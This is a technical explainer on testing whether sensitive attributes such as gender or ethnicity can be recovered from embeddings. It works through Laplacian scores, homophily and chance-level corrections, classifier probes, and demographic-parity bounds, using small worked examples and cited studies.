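# Measuring Whether a Sensitive Attribute Can Be Recovered from an Embedding: Laplacian Scores, Label Homogeneity and Classifier Probes

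## Embeddings, sensitive attributes and what "recoverable" means

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person or an item as a point, with similar people or items close together. Software computes embeddings from records such as purchase histories, medical scans and application forms, and other programs then use the embeddings instead of the records. A sensitive attribute, or protected attribute, is a characteristic that decisions should not depend on, such as gender, ethnicity or age. An embedding can reveal such an attribute even when nobody supplied it. Two common ways to check for this are to measure how often near neighbours in the embedding share the attribute, using the Laplacian score, and to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embedding.

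Suppose a film service computes two numbers for each user from nothing but the user's ratings, so that people with similar taste get similar numbers. Six users might come out like this:

| User | First number | Second number | Gender (not an input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.8 | woman |
| Bea | 0.7 | 0.9 | woman |
| Cara | 0.4 | 0.3 | woman |
| Dan | 0.6 | 0.6 | man |
| Eli | 0.3 | 0.2 | man |
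| Finn | 0.1 | 0.3 | man |

The software never received the last column, and neither number represents gender or any other named attribute. Whether gender can still be recovered from the numbers depends on the pattern they form.

### Neighbours, accuracy and AUC

Closeness in an embedding usually means straight-line distance. Ada and Bea are each other's nearest neighbours, at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. Dan's nearest neighbour is also Bea, at about 0.32. A k-nearest-neighbour graph links every point to its k closest points. With k = 1, the six users give four links: Ada–Bea, Bea–Dan, Cara–Eli and Eli–Finn. Two of the four join users of the same gender. *Fair Neighbor Embedding* (Peltonen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates each person's attribute from those of their neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight and leaving out the person's own value.

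A classifier is a rule that takes in an embedding and returns a guess at the attribute. A flexible rule can memorise the people in the data, so analysts fit it on one group of people, the training set, and test it on others, the test set. No person's records may appear in both. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) split one of its two datasets, which had 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients, into 76,205 scans for training, 12,673 for choosing between models and 38,240 for testing, with no patient in more than one part.

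Accuracy is the share of correct guesses, and it misleads when one group is larger. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) reports that a classifier predicted gender from users' vectors with 77.8% accuracy. But 71.7% of the users were men, so always guessing "man" would be 71.7% accurate, and using the vectors added about six points. For age, in seven brackets, the classifier was 44.9% accurate and the largest bracket held 34.7% of users, so the vectors added about ten points.

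Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, removes the reward for guessing the larger one. Always answering "man" is right for 100% of men and 0% of women, which averages to 50%. The correction matters most when one group is small. Take 900 people in group A, 100 in group B, and an embedding with only two positions:

| Position | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 760 | 40 |
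| Right | 140 | 60 |

Group A is the majority in both positions, so the most accurate rule always answers "A". It scores 90% without using the embedding. The rule "B on the right, A on the left" has a plain accuracy of only 82%, but it is right for 84% of A and 60% of B, a balanced accuracy of 72%. The embedding therefore carries information about the group that plain accuracy does not reveal.

Many classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting half. Treat the first number in the film table as a score for "woman". The woman scores higher in eight of the nine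 possible pairs of a woman and a man, all except Cara and Dan, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Six people are far too few to support any conclusion. A score unrelated to the attribute has an expected AUC of 0.5 whatever the group sizes, but the paper adds that a score with an overall AUC of 0.5 can still separate the groups within some part of the population.

### Proxy features

A bank that deletes the ethnicity column from its loan data has the same problem as the film service. Some of the remaining columns act as proxies, meaning that they stand in for the missing one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example: a system learns that people from a certain postcode often default, and the postcode correlates with racial origin, so the bank ends up refusing people of that origin using a criterion that looks neutral. Solon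 Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for the underlying problem that other data also encode, in effect, membership of a protected group.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the commonly suspected proxies in lending, and adopts an existing distinction between simple proxies, where one feature reveals the group, and complex ones, where a set of features reveals it jointly. A reviewer who checks columns one at a time can miss a complex proxy. Even a simple proxy can escape notice if it concerns few people. Suppose a feature equals 1 for 5% of a group's members and 0 for everyone else. Predicting group membership from this feature gives a balanced accuracy of only 52.5%, but the feature fully discloses the membership of the people it marks. Sharma therefore tests a feature at its most revealing value rather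 than on average.

Embeddings combine many features, so the main worry is complex proxies, where several features together reveal a sensitive attribute. Obvious proxies may explain little of a model's ability to predict the attribute. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that models predicted race from mammograms with an AUC of 0.81, while breast density alone gave 0.54 and density with age gave 0.61. For chest X-rays, body-mass index alone gave 0.55, far below the AUC of models given the images.

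The information also tends to survive the step from raw features to embedding. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, trained classifiers to predict gender, race and age from census data for Alabama. The average AUC was 0.783 with the raw features, excluding the sensitive one, and 0.746 with the embedding that a small general-purpose model for tables computed from those features. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested embeddings from five models on two sets of brain scans. The models had not been trained to recognise sex, but classifiers predicted it from the embeddings with balanced accuracies between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on the model and the dataset. A sensitive attribute can also show up without a prediction task. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld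 age and income from a method that arranges similar records near each other on a grid. They found that people were still ordered by the withheld attribute along one axis of the result, with rank correlations of up to 0.85.

Peltonen and colleagues point out that nearly every feature may have some dependence on the sensitive attribute, so an analyst who also deletes all the proxies may have little left to analyse. Inspecting column names is not enough to establish whether the attribute can be recovered. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) identifies the issue as "the information carried by the representation", so the definition of "recoverable" should not refer to columns.

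### The definition, and four claims to keep apart

A sensitive attribute S is recoverable from an embedding Z when the two are statistically dependent. For a binary attribute, this means that the two groups are distributed differently over the embedding: P(Z | S = 0) ≠ P(Z | S = 1). If the distributions are identical, knowing a person's position in the embedding does not change the probability that S = 1. *Fair Representations by Compression* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2021) expresses the same idea using mutual information, which is zero when Z and S are independent and positive otherwise.

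The definition matches the everyday sense of "recoverable", which is "predictable better than chance by some method", provided that accuracy means balanced accuracy. If the distributions differ, some region of the embedding contains a share a of one group and a smaller share b of the other. A rule that guesses the first group inside that region and the second group outside it has a balanced accuracy of ½(a + 1 − b), which exceeds ½ because a exceeds b. If the distributions are the same, a equals b in every region and every rule scores exactly ½. An attribute can be recoverable even if every attempt so far to recover it has failed, because the definition requires only that such a region exist.

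Papers and audits often slide between four statements about Z and S:

- Presence: Z and S are dependent. This is recoverability itself.
- Clustering: nearby points share the value of S more often than they would in a random mixture.
- Linear readability: a fitted linear classifier, which adds up the coordinates with weights, predicts S better than chance.
- Use: a later decision depends on the information about S that Z contains.

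Clustering and linear readability each imply presence, but presence implies neither, and neither implies the other. For example, one group could lie near the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each. Neighbours would almost always share the attribute, and checking whether the two numbers have the same sign would recover it for everybody. But both groups have the same average position, so logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, gives every person the same score, as He and colleagues explain. The best straight line classifies only three of the four corners correctly. The reverse can happen when one coordinate differs slightly but consistently between the groups. A linear rule can then recover the attribute, but people don't cluster by it because large differences in the other coordinates determine who is near whom.

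An embedding can contain a sensitive attribute even when a linear model can't read it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this for chest X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They subtracted from each embedding the part that a linear formula could predict from sex or race, and a small neural network still recovered sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

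Whether a model uses an attribute is a separate question from whether the attribute can be recovered. In the same study, sex could be recovered from the original embeddings with an AUC of 0.942, but removing its linear signal lowered the AUC for detecting medical findings by less than 0.001.

### How large a gap in decisions recoverability allows

The presence of a sensitive attribute in an embedding matters even if it does not show that the attribute is used. One reason is that whoever computes an embedding often gives it to others and cannot know what they will do with it. How well the attribute can be recovered limits how unequally they could treat the groups.

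The relevant notion of equality is demographic parity, which holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. Let g be any rule that receives only Z and answers yes or no, for instance to a loan. Write p₁ for the share of group 1 that gets a yes and p₀ for the share of group 0, and suppose p₁ is the larger. The same rule can do a different job, guessing the group: read each yes as "group 1" and each no as "group 0". This guesser is right for a share p₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − p₀ of group 0, so its balanced accuracy is

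½(p₁ + 1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

The gap p₁ − p₀ is therefore twice that balanced accuracy, minus 1. Let B be the balanced accuracy of the best possible classifier of S. No guesser beats it, and hence

p₁ − p₀ ≤ 2B − 1.

If p₀ is larger, the same argument holds with the guesses reversed. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) give essentially this proof in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

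With B = 0.60 the gap can reach 0.20. An embedding with three regions shows how:

| Region | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At each position, the best possible classifier picks the group whose members are more likely to be there, as *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) proves in general. Here that gives B = ½(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.60. A lender who approves only the people on the right approves 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. This gap of 0.20 is the largest possible at B = 0.60, so one group can be approved at twice the rate of the other even when the best classifier errs on four people in ten. A lender who approved only the people in the middle region would have no gap. At B = ½ the largest possible gap is zero, which agrees with a theorem in *Generating Fair Universal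 Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) that any algorithm working from a representation independent of S satisfies demographic parity.

B is the balanced accuracy of the best possible classifier, but an auditor has only the one they trained. If that classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on a large test set, B is at least about 0.52, and some decision rule produces a gap of about 0.04, because using the classifier itself to make decisions would produce that gap. A better classifier might produce a larger gap, so inserting 0.52 into the formula does not give an upper bound.

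The difference can be large. Balunović and colleagues examined methods that train an embedding to prevent a classifier from recovering S, while the classifier is trained to recover it. For one method, on a standard set of census records, classifiers of the type used in training reached an accuracy of 50.00%. After a simple preprocessing step, another classifier reached 85.18%. These are plain accuracies, but if they were balanced, the apparent ceiling would rise from 0 to 0.70. The method of Madras and colleagues was trained against a network with a single layer of eight units, which reached 72.05%. A network with three layers of 200 units reached 84.58% on the same embeddings.

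Computing B exactly would require the true distribution of both groups over the whole embedding, which is hard to estimate when the embedding has many coordinates. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid this by allowing the embedding only a limited number of distinct values. They can then count each group at each value, add a margin for sampling error and obtain an upper limit on B that holds with 95% confidence. On health data with age as the sensitive attribute, the classifier they trained had a gap of 26.2%, and the guaranteed ceiling was 39.1%. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same embedding, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had gaps well above 26.2%, but all stayed under the ceiling.

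The bound concerns demographic parity, which Madras and colleagues consider less useful when the groups differ in the outcome at issue, such as repayment. In that case, one can apply the same reasoning separately to people who repaid and people who did not. The bound also covers only rules whose sole input is Z, so it does not apply when an insurer feeds a model both the embedding and a postcode. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* warns that examining the encoder alone can miss a proxy that becomes available only in the final model.

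## The Laplacian score and how to calculate it

He, Cai and Niyogi (2005) proposed the Laplacian score in *Laplacian Score for Feature Selection* as a way to choose which features of a dataset to keep. A feature is a column that holds one number for each point. Points of the same class often lie close together, so they reasoned that a column with similar values at neighbouring points probably helps to tell the classes apart. The score measures how much a column varies between neighbouring points, and a lower score means less variation.

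To check an embedding for a sensitive attribute, an analyst computes the score for that attribute instead of a feature column. A low score then means that neighbours in the embedding tend to share the attribute. Although low scores are desirable in feature selection, an auditor treats one as a warning that the attribute may be recoverable from the embedding.

### The 2005 score

The calculation starts from a neighbour graph. He, Cai and Niyogi link two points if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. Every point therefore has at least k links, and some have more because nearness is not always mutual. Among the six film users of the previous section, Dan's nearest neighbour is Bea, but Bea's is Ada. With k = 1, Bea is therefore linked to both, and the users form two chains, Ada–Bea–Dan and Cara–Eli–Finn, in which the middle user has two links and the others have one.

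Each link then gets a weight,

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−(distance between i and j)² / t),

where t is a constant that the analyst picks. Pairs without a link get weight 0. Close neighbours count for more: with t = 0.1, the link between Cara and Eli has weight 0.82 and the longer one between Bea and Dan has weight 0.37. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) replaces t with the product of two distances, from i to its K-th nearest neighbour and from j to its own. This adjusts the weights to how crowded each part of the data is. The simplest choice is to give every link a weight of 1, and the examples below do so.

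The weights form a square table S with a row and a column for every point. D is a table of the same size that holds each point's total link weight on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With weights of 1, that total is the point's number of links, or its degree. The difference L = D − S is the graph Laplacian, which gives the score its name. For the first chain of film users, L is:

| | Ada | Bea | Dan |
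|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bea | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dan | 0 | −1 | 1 |

L is useful because of what happens when a column of values f multiplies it from both sides. For this chain, fᵀLf works out as (f_Ada − f_Bea)² + (f_Bea − f_Dan)². In general,

fᵀLf = the sum, over all links, of Sᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The sum is small when linked points have similar values, but it also depends on the units. Dividing every value in a column by ten would make the sum a hundred times smaller without changing the pattern. The score therefore compares the sum with how widely the column varies overall. It first subtracts an average μ from each value, counting each point in proportion to its total link weight:

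μ = Σ Dᵢᵢfᵢ / Σ Dᵢᵢ, f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − μ.

The score is then

f̃ᵀLf̃ / f̃ᵀDf̃.

Subtracting μ doesn't change the numerator, since it contains only differences. The denominator is the sum of Dᵢᵢ(fᵢ − μ)², a variance that gives more weight to well-connected points. He, Cai and Niyogi note that replacing D with the identity matrix in this step gives the ordinary variance.

For the first number in the film table, the squared differences along the four links are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, so the numerator is 0.10. The average is 0.5 when Bea and Eli are counted twice, and the denominator is 0.50. The score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. It is low, as expected, because the first number helped determine who was near whom. Gender played no part in that. With women coded as 1 and men as 0, two of the four links join different values, so the numerator is 2. The denominator is also 2, so the score is 1.00.

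Subtracting μ centres the column, which prevents it from looking smooth just because its values are far from zero. Suppose the film service adds 1 to every user's first number. Without centring, the denominator would rise from 2.50 to 18.50 and the score would fall from 0.04 to 0.005, although nothing about the users had changed. With centring, the score is 0.20 before and after the change.

In the worst case, a column with the same value for everybody gets a perfect score of 0 without centring, even though it contains no information. With centring, the numerator and denominator are both 0, and He, Cai and Niyogi exclude the column. *Multiscale methods for signal selection in single-cell data* (2022) points out that nearly constant columns get high scores. For example, a column that is 0 for Ada and 1 for the other five film users scores 1/7, or 0.14, without centring and 8/7, or 1.14, with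 it. The same happens with a sensitive attribute that nearly everyone shares.

### What a low score says about a column

He, Cai and Niyogi also connected their score to the older Fisher score, which requires class labels and divides the variation between classes by the variation within them. Suppose the graph links every point to all points of its own class, including itself, regardless of distance, with weight 1/nₗ, where nₗ is the number of points in the class. The numerator of the Laplacian score then equals the variation within classes and the denominator equals the total variation, so the score is the share of a column's variance that lies within classes. This equals 1/(1 + F), where F is the Fisher score. With gender as the class, the first number in the film table scores 0.60, meaning that 60% of its variance is among people of the same gender.

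An ordinary neighbour graph requires no labels and can sometimes replace the class graph. On a standard dataset of four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers of three species, the Laplacian score with k of 15 or more ranked the measurements in the same order as the Fisher score, with petal length first and petal width second. Ranking by variance alone put sepal length second, although a classifier using only sepal length got 41% of the flowers wrong, compared with 12% using only petal width.

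The second test used photographs of 68 people, 24 of each person under different lighting, with 1,024 pixels per picture. He, Cai and Niyogi kept the 200 pixels with the lowest Laplacian scores and grouped the pictures with a standard clustering method. The grouping matched the people with an accuracy of 0.608. The 200 pixels with the highest variance gave 0.316, and all 1,024 pixels gave 0.332.

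Later evidence on feature selection is less favourable. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets. Models that used features chosen by Laplacian score predicted worse than models that used randomly chosen features. However, the score was among the best methods at choosing similar features when the data were resampled and at rejecting added columns of pure noise. The calculation does not use the outcome to be predicted, so a column can follow the neighbourhoods closely and still be useless for predicting that outcome. This weakness matters less in an attribute check, where the analyst scores the attribute itself.

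### Scoring a label

Researchers had already measured labels on a graph of embedded points when the next version of the score appeared. *Compressive Embedding and Visualization using Graphs* (2017) observed that the usual numerical measures of an embedding's quality checked whether points had kept their neighbours and did not use labels. It proposed three measures that use labels, all computed on a k-nearest-neighbour graph of the embedded points.

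Kang, García García and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional t-SNE*, introduced the normalised Laplacian score. Their method draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while discounting a label that the analyst names, and they wanted to know whether neighbours in the drawing still shared that label. They build the graph from the finished embedding and give every link a weight of 1, so a table A of ones and zeros takes the place of S. For each value l of the label, they make a column fₗ that contains 1 for the nₗ points with that value and 0 for the rest. The score for n points is

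Σₗ (nₗ/n) · (fₗᵀNfₗ) / (fₗᵀfₗ), where N = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2).

Giving each value its own column keeps arbitrary codes from affecting the score. If an analyst coded three ethnic groups as 0, 1 and 2 in a single column, a link between the first and third groups would count four times as much as a link between the first and second, because the score squares differences. For a numeric attribute, such as age in years, the 2005 score can use the numbers directly.

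N is the Laplacian after an adjustment for the number of links. It has 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each link, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the degrees of the two points. The division by fₗᵀfₗ, which is simply nₗ, gives an average per member of the group, and the factor nₗ/n weights each group by its size. The two group sizes cancel, which leaves a form that is easy to compute by hand:

score = 1 − (2/n) · (the sum of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) over links whose two ends share a label).

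Kang and colleagues work through an example with six points and k = 2. Points 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, and points 4, 5 and 6 form another. Each point has two links, so each link between points with the same label adds ½ to the sum. If the labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, all six links join matching labels and the score is 1 − (2/6)(3) = 0. If the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, only one link in each triangle joins matching labels, and the score is 1 − (2/6)(1) ≈ 0.67.

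The original formula gives the same answer. In the second labelling, four links join a point with label 0 to a point with label 1, so f₀ᵀLf₀ = 4. Every point has degree 2, so dividing by 2 gives f₀ᵀNf₀ = 2. Dividing that by the three points with label 0 gives 0.67. The calculation for label 1 is identical, so the weighted average is also 0.67.

Anyone who programs the score from the published formulas should check it against this example, because the formulas are inconsistent. The journal article defines the Laplacian as A − D in the main text but uses D − A in the appendix. D − A must be the intended definition, because A − D reverses every sign and would give −0.67 here, which is outside the stated range.

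The preprint of the same paper, by Kang, García García and colleagues (2019), also prints A − D, and its formula lacks the division by fₗᵀfₗ. Even with the sign corrected, that formula gives 2 for the second labelling instead of 0.67. The result also grows with the amount of data, so scores are not comparable between datasets of different sizes. Ten separate copies of the two triangles would score 20, although people's neighbours would be as mixed as before.

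### Why the normalised score lies between 0 and 1

The appendix of the journal article proves the range for any undirected graph in which no point links to itself. For the lower limit, it writes the numerator for any column x as a sum over links:

xᵀNx = Σ (xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ)².

A sum of squares can't be negative, so no group's term is below 0.

For the upper limit, the proof writes N as I − Ã, where I is the identity matrix and Ã has the positive entry 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each link. Each group's term is then

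fₗᵀNfₗ / fₗᵀfₗ = 1 − fₗᵀÃfₗ / fₗᵀfₗ.

No entry of fₗ or Ã is negative, so the subtracted part is at least 0 and the term is at most 1. The score is a weighted average of these terms, so it lies in the same range. It reaches 1 only if no link joins two points with the same label.

The upper limit depends on fₗ containing only ones and zeros. For a column that may contain negative numbers, the same appendix proves a limit of 2. The centred column in the 2005 score does contain negative numbers, and the score reaches 2 for two people who have opposite attribute values and are linked only to each other.

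### When the score is a simple count

If every point has the same number of links d, the normalised score equals the disagreement rate, the fraction of links that join points with different labels. Each link whose ends agree contributes 1/d to the sum in the short formula, and n points with d links each make nd/2 links. The score is therefore 1 minus the fraction of links whose ends agree. In the triangles labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, four of the six links join different labels, so the score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

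Heiter, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Revised Conditional t-SNE*, describe the Laplacian score the same way, as the fraction of nearest neighbours with a different label. Two of them, Kang and Jefrey Lijffijt, also worked on the original paper. Their wording suggests that the score can be calculated without matrices, by listing each person's k nearest neighbours, counting those with a different attribute value, and dividing the total by nk.

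This count treats nearness as one-way. Each person's list has exactly k neighbours, however many other lists that person appears on, and two people who are on each other's lists count twice. If A records these one-way lists and D counts the entries on each person's list, every diagonal entry of D is k, and the matrix formula gives exactly Heiter and colleagues' fraction. However, the proof of the range assumes two-way links, and making the links two-way gives some people more than k neighbours.

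### Unequal numbers of links

Kang and colleagues say that they normalise the Laplacian "to obtain a score that is insensitive to node degrees". The result still depends on degrees. Take a chain of three points that all have the same label. No link joins different labels, so the disagreement rate is 0. The point in the middle has two links and each end has one, so each link contributes 1/√2 to the sum. The normalised score is

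1 − (2/3)(2/√2) ≈ 0.057.

The 0.057 arises because the lower-limit formula compares xᵢ/√dᵢ with xⱼ/√dⱼ, so two linked points that share a label still add to the score if their degrees differ. The 2005 score doesn't have this problem, because its numerator compares the values themselves. Suppose Ada, Bea and Dan all live in the north and Cara, Eli and Finn all live in the south. Neighbours then always share a region, so the 2005 score is 0. The normalised score is 0.057, because each region is a three-point chain whose middle point has degree 2 and whose end points have degree 1.

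The discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose one person is at (0, 0) and four others are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The person at the centre is the nearest neighbour of the other four, so with k = 1 the graph is a star. If all five people share the attribute, the disagreement rate is 0 but the normalised score is 0.20. In an embedding with eight coordinates, the same arrangement has 16 people around the centre and a normalised score of 0.53. An auditor who saw only the normalised score might conclude that the attribute was well mixed, even though everyone has the same value.

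Choosing a larger k does not necessarily solve the problem, because the discrepancy depends on the ratio between degrees. If every link joins a point with a links to a point with b links, and all points share a label, the score is

1 − 2√(ab)/(a + b).

This gives 0.057 for degrees of 1 and 2, and also for 10 and 20. For 10 and 40 it gives 0.20, the same as for the star of five. The discrepancy is small if most links join points with similar degrees, so an auditor who uses the matrix formula should check how the degrees vary.

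The normalised score can also fall below the disagreement rate. For example, suppose there are five people and k = 1. Two share a label and are linked only to each other, and the other three form a chain with labels 0, 1, 0. Both links in the chain join different labels, so two of the graph's three links disagree, a rate of 0.67, but the normalised score is 0.60. The score behaves here like an average over people instead of links, because three of the five people have only neighbours with a different label.

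With a small change, the formula would equal the disagreement rate on any graph. The change is to sum fₗᵀLfₗ and fₗᵀDfₗ separately over the label values, then divide the first total by the second. The first total counts each disagreeing link twice, once for each label, and the second counts every link twice, once for each end, so the ratio is the fraction of links that disagree. Counting links to compute this fraction directly takes less work.

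### How the two scores treat group size

The 2005 score and the normalised score differ in another way that matters for sensitive attributes, which often divide people into unequal groups. Let p be the share of people with one of two attribute values, r the disagreement rate and d the number of links that everyone has. The numerator of the 2005 score is the number of disagreeing links, r·nd/2. The centred column takes the value 1 − p for a share p of the people and −p for the rest, so the denominator is d·n·p(1 − p). Dividing gives

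2005 score = r / (2p(1 − p)).

The divisor 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two people drawn independently from the population have different values. The 2005 score is therefore close to 1 when neighbours differ about as often as random pairs, whatever the group sizes. This correction for group size comes from the centring step, which He, Cai and Niyogi introduced to stop constant columns from getting a perfect score. If degrees differ, the formula still holds as long as p is the group's share of link ends rather than its share of people.

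The normalised score has no centring step. When all degrees are equal, it is r, which depends heavily on the group sizes. Suppose two populations of 1,000 have equal degrees, one split into groups of 500 and 500 and the other into groups of 900 and 100. In both, 18% of links join people from different groups, so the normalised score is 0.18. In the first population, random pairs would differ half the time, so neighbours share the attribute far more often than random pairs. In the second, random pairs would differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so there is no sign of clustering. The 2005 score distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.36 for the first and 1.00 for the second.

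| Graph and attribute | Disagreement rate | Normalised score | 2005 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles, labels 000111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two triangles, labels 010101 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Film users, gender | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Film users, region | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Groups of 500 and 500, equal degrees | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Groups of 900 and 100, equal degrees | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

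An overall score of 0.18 can also hide how different the two groups' neighbourhoods are. In the population of 900 and 100, 90% of the minority's links lead to the majority, while only 10% of the majority's links lead to the minority. The normalised score weights these figures by group size: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. *GFLC* (2025), a method for correcting unreliable labels in fair classification, calculates disagreement for each person by adding up the weighted squared differences between that person's label and their neighbours' labels. It treats a high total as a sign that the label may be wrong, but notes that minority members with many links to the other group also get high totals. If the label is a sensitive attribute, an auditor can use the same calculation to find people whose neighbours are mostly from their own group, even when the overall score looks unremarkable.

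Kang and colleagues recognise that unequal group sizes lower the values their score can reach. They use this to explain why removing ethnicity from an embedding of census records, in which most people were white, raised the score less than removing more evenly distributed labels did in other datasets. They compare each score with the score for randomly shuffled labels rather than changing the formula.

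## Chance level, group size and the choice of neighbourhood

To interpret a Laplacian score, an auditor needs to know the chance level, which is the score expected if the attribute were unrelated to position in the embedding. The chance level depends on the sizes of the groups. In the two populations of 1,000 in the previous section, a score of 0.18 indicated strong clustering with groups of 500 and 500 but no clustering with groups of 900 and 100. The score also depends on which points the auditor counts as neighbours.

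### The score under shuffled labels

Suppose an auditor keeps the neighbour graph fixed and deals the attribute values out again at random, so that each group keeps its size. The person at one end of a link gets value l with probability n_l/n, where n_l is the size of that group. Of the other n − 1 people, n − n_l have a different value, so the person at the other end then differs with probability (n − n_l)/(n − 1). Adding up over the groups gives the probability that the two ends disagree:

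chance level = Σ n_l(n − n_l) / (n(n − 1)).

This probability is the same for every link, so it is also the expected disagreement rate of the whole graph, whatever its shape. Heiter and colleagues use it as their baseline. For 1,000 people in two groups it gives:

| Group sizes | Calculation | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 2 × 500 × 500 / (1,000 × 999) | 0.50 |
| 600 and 400 | 2 × 600 × 400 / (1,000 × 999) | 0.48 |
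| 900 and 100 | 2 × 900 × 100 / (1,000 × 999) | 0.18 |

Having more than two groups raises the chance level. Heiter and colleagues tested their method on pancreas cells processed with five technologies. The groups ranged from 638 to 8,569 cells, and the chance level was 0.61. A score of 0.55 would therefore indicate some clustering among these cells, but it would be above chance for two large groups of any relative size.

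Group size also explains why removing ethnicity from census records had a smaller effect than Kang and colleagues saw with other labels. They sampled 1,000 people from the UCI Adult dataset and coded ethnicity as white or other. If 85% of a sample were white, for example, even perfect removal would raise the score only to about 0.26. Across their experiments, shuffled labels often scored far below the theoretical maximum of 1, but above almost every score from a real embedding.

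The formula gives the chance level of the disagreement rate, but the chance level of the matrix version of the score can be higher. In a star of five people with groups of three and two, the expected disagreement rate is 0.60, but the expected normalised Laplacian score is 0.68 because the centre has more links than the others. An auditor who uses the matrix version should also compute the score on shuffled labels instead of relying on the formula.

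### Correcting for chance

Dividing by the chance level makes scores easier to compare:

corrected score = 1 − score / chance level.

The result is 1 if neighbours never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as random pairs, and negative if they disagree more often. Of the two populations with a score of 0.18, the one with equal groups has a result of 0.64, and the one with groups of 900 and 100 has a result of 0.

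Network scientists have long used the same quantity under the name of assortativity coefficient. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it for links without a direction as

r = (Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢ²) / (1 − Σaᵢ²),

where eᵢᵢ is the fraction of links that join two members of group i and aᵢ is the fraction of link ends that belong to group i. The first sum is the share of links whose ends agree, which is 1 − D if D is the disagreement rate. The second is the share that would agree if link ends were paired at random, which is 1 − C if C is the chance level. Substituting gives r = (C − D)/C = 1 − D/C.

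Newman calculates the assortativity coefficient r for heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco in 1992, using a version for links that join two different kinds of node, here a man and a woman. About 26% of the partnerships joined people from different racial groups, compared with 69% under random pairing, so r is 0.62.

For two groups, the 2005 Laplacian score equals D/C, so the assortativity coefficient is 1 minus the score. Among the film users, gender had a 2005 score of 1.00 and so an assortativity of 0, while region had a score of 0 and an assortativity of 1.

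The two chance levels differ slightly in what they hold constant. Assortativity compares the network with a randomly rewired one, as *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) explains. The rewiring preserves each group's total number of links, but shuffling the labels can change it. The two chance levels are almost the same if everyone has the same number of links, but they can differ a lot if people in one group have fewer.

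*On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) reports data on 311,755 users of the coding platform GitHub, 6% of them women. (The published table swaps the headings of two columns of link counts.) About 9.7% of links join a woman and a man. Women have 5.3% of the link ends, so the expected share under rewiring is 10.1%, and the assortativity is 0.04. The expected share under shuffling is about 11.3%, which gives a corrected score of 0.14. The corrected score is higher partly because women have fewer links than men.

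In an embedding, members of a group with fewer links are seldom anyone's near neighbour. This difference in position can reveal the attribute. Shuffled labels are therefore the better baseline for detecting any leak, while assortativity is the better measure of whether members of a group are near one another.

### What a comparable measure needs

Researchers who study machine learning on graphs use the term homophily for the tendency of links to join similar points. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, list what a homophily measure needs if people are to compare its values across datasets:

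- Maximal agreement: every graph in which all links match has the same, highest value.
- Minimal agreement: every graph in which no links match has the same, lowest value.
- Constant baseline: the value is the same whenever links are independent of labels, whatever the number and sizes of the groups.
- Empty class tolerance: adding a label that nobody has does not change the value.
- Monotonicity: adding a matching link raises the value, and adding a disagreeing link lowers it.

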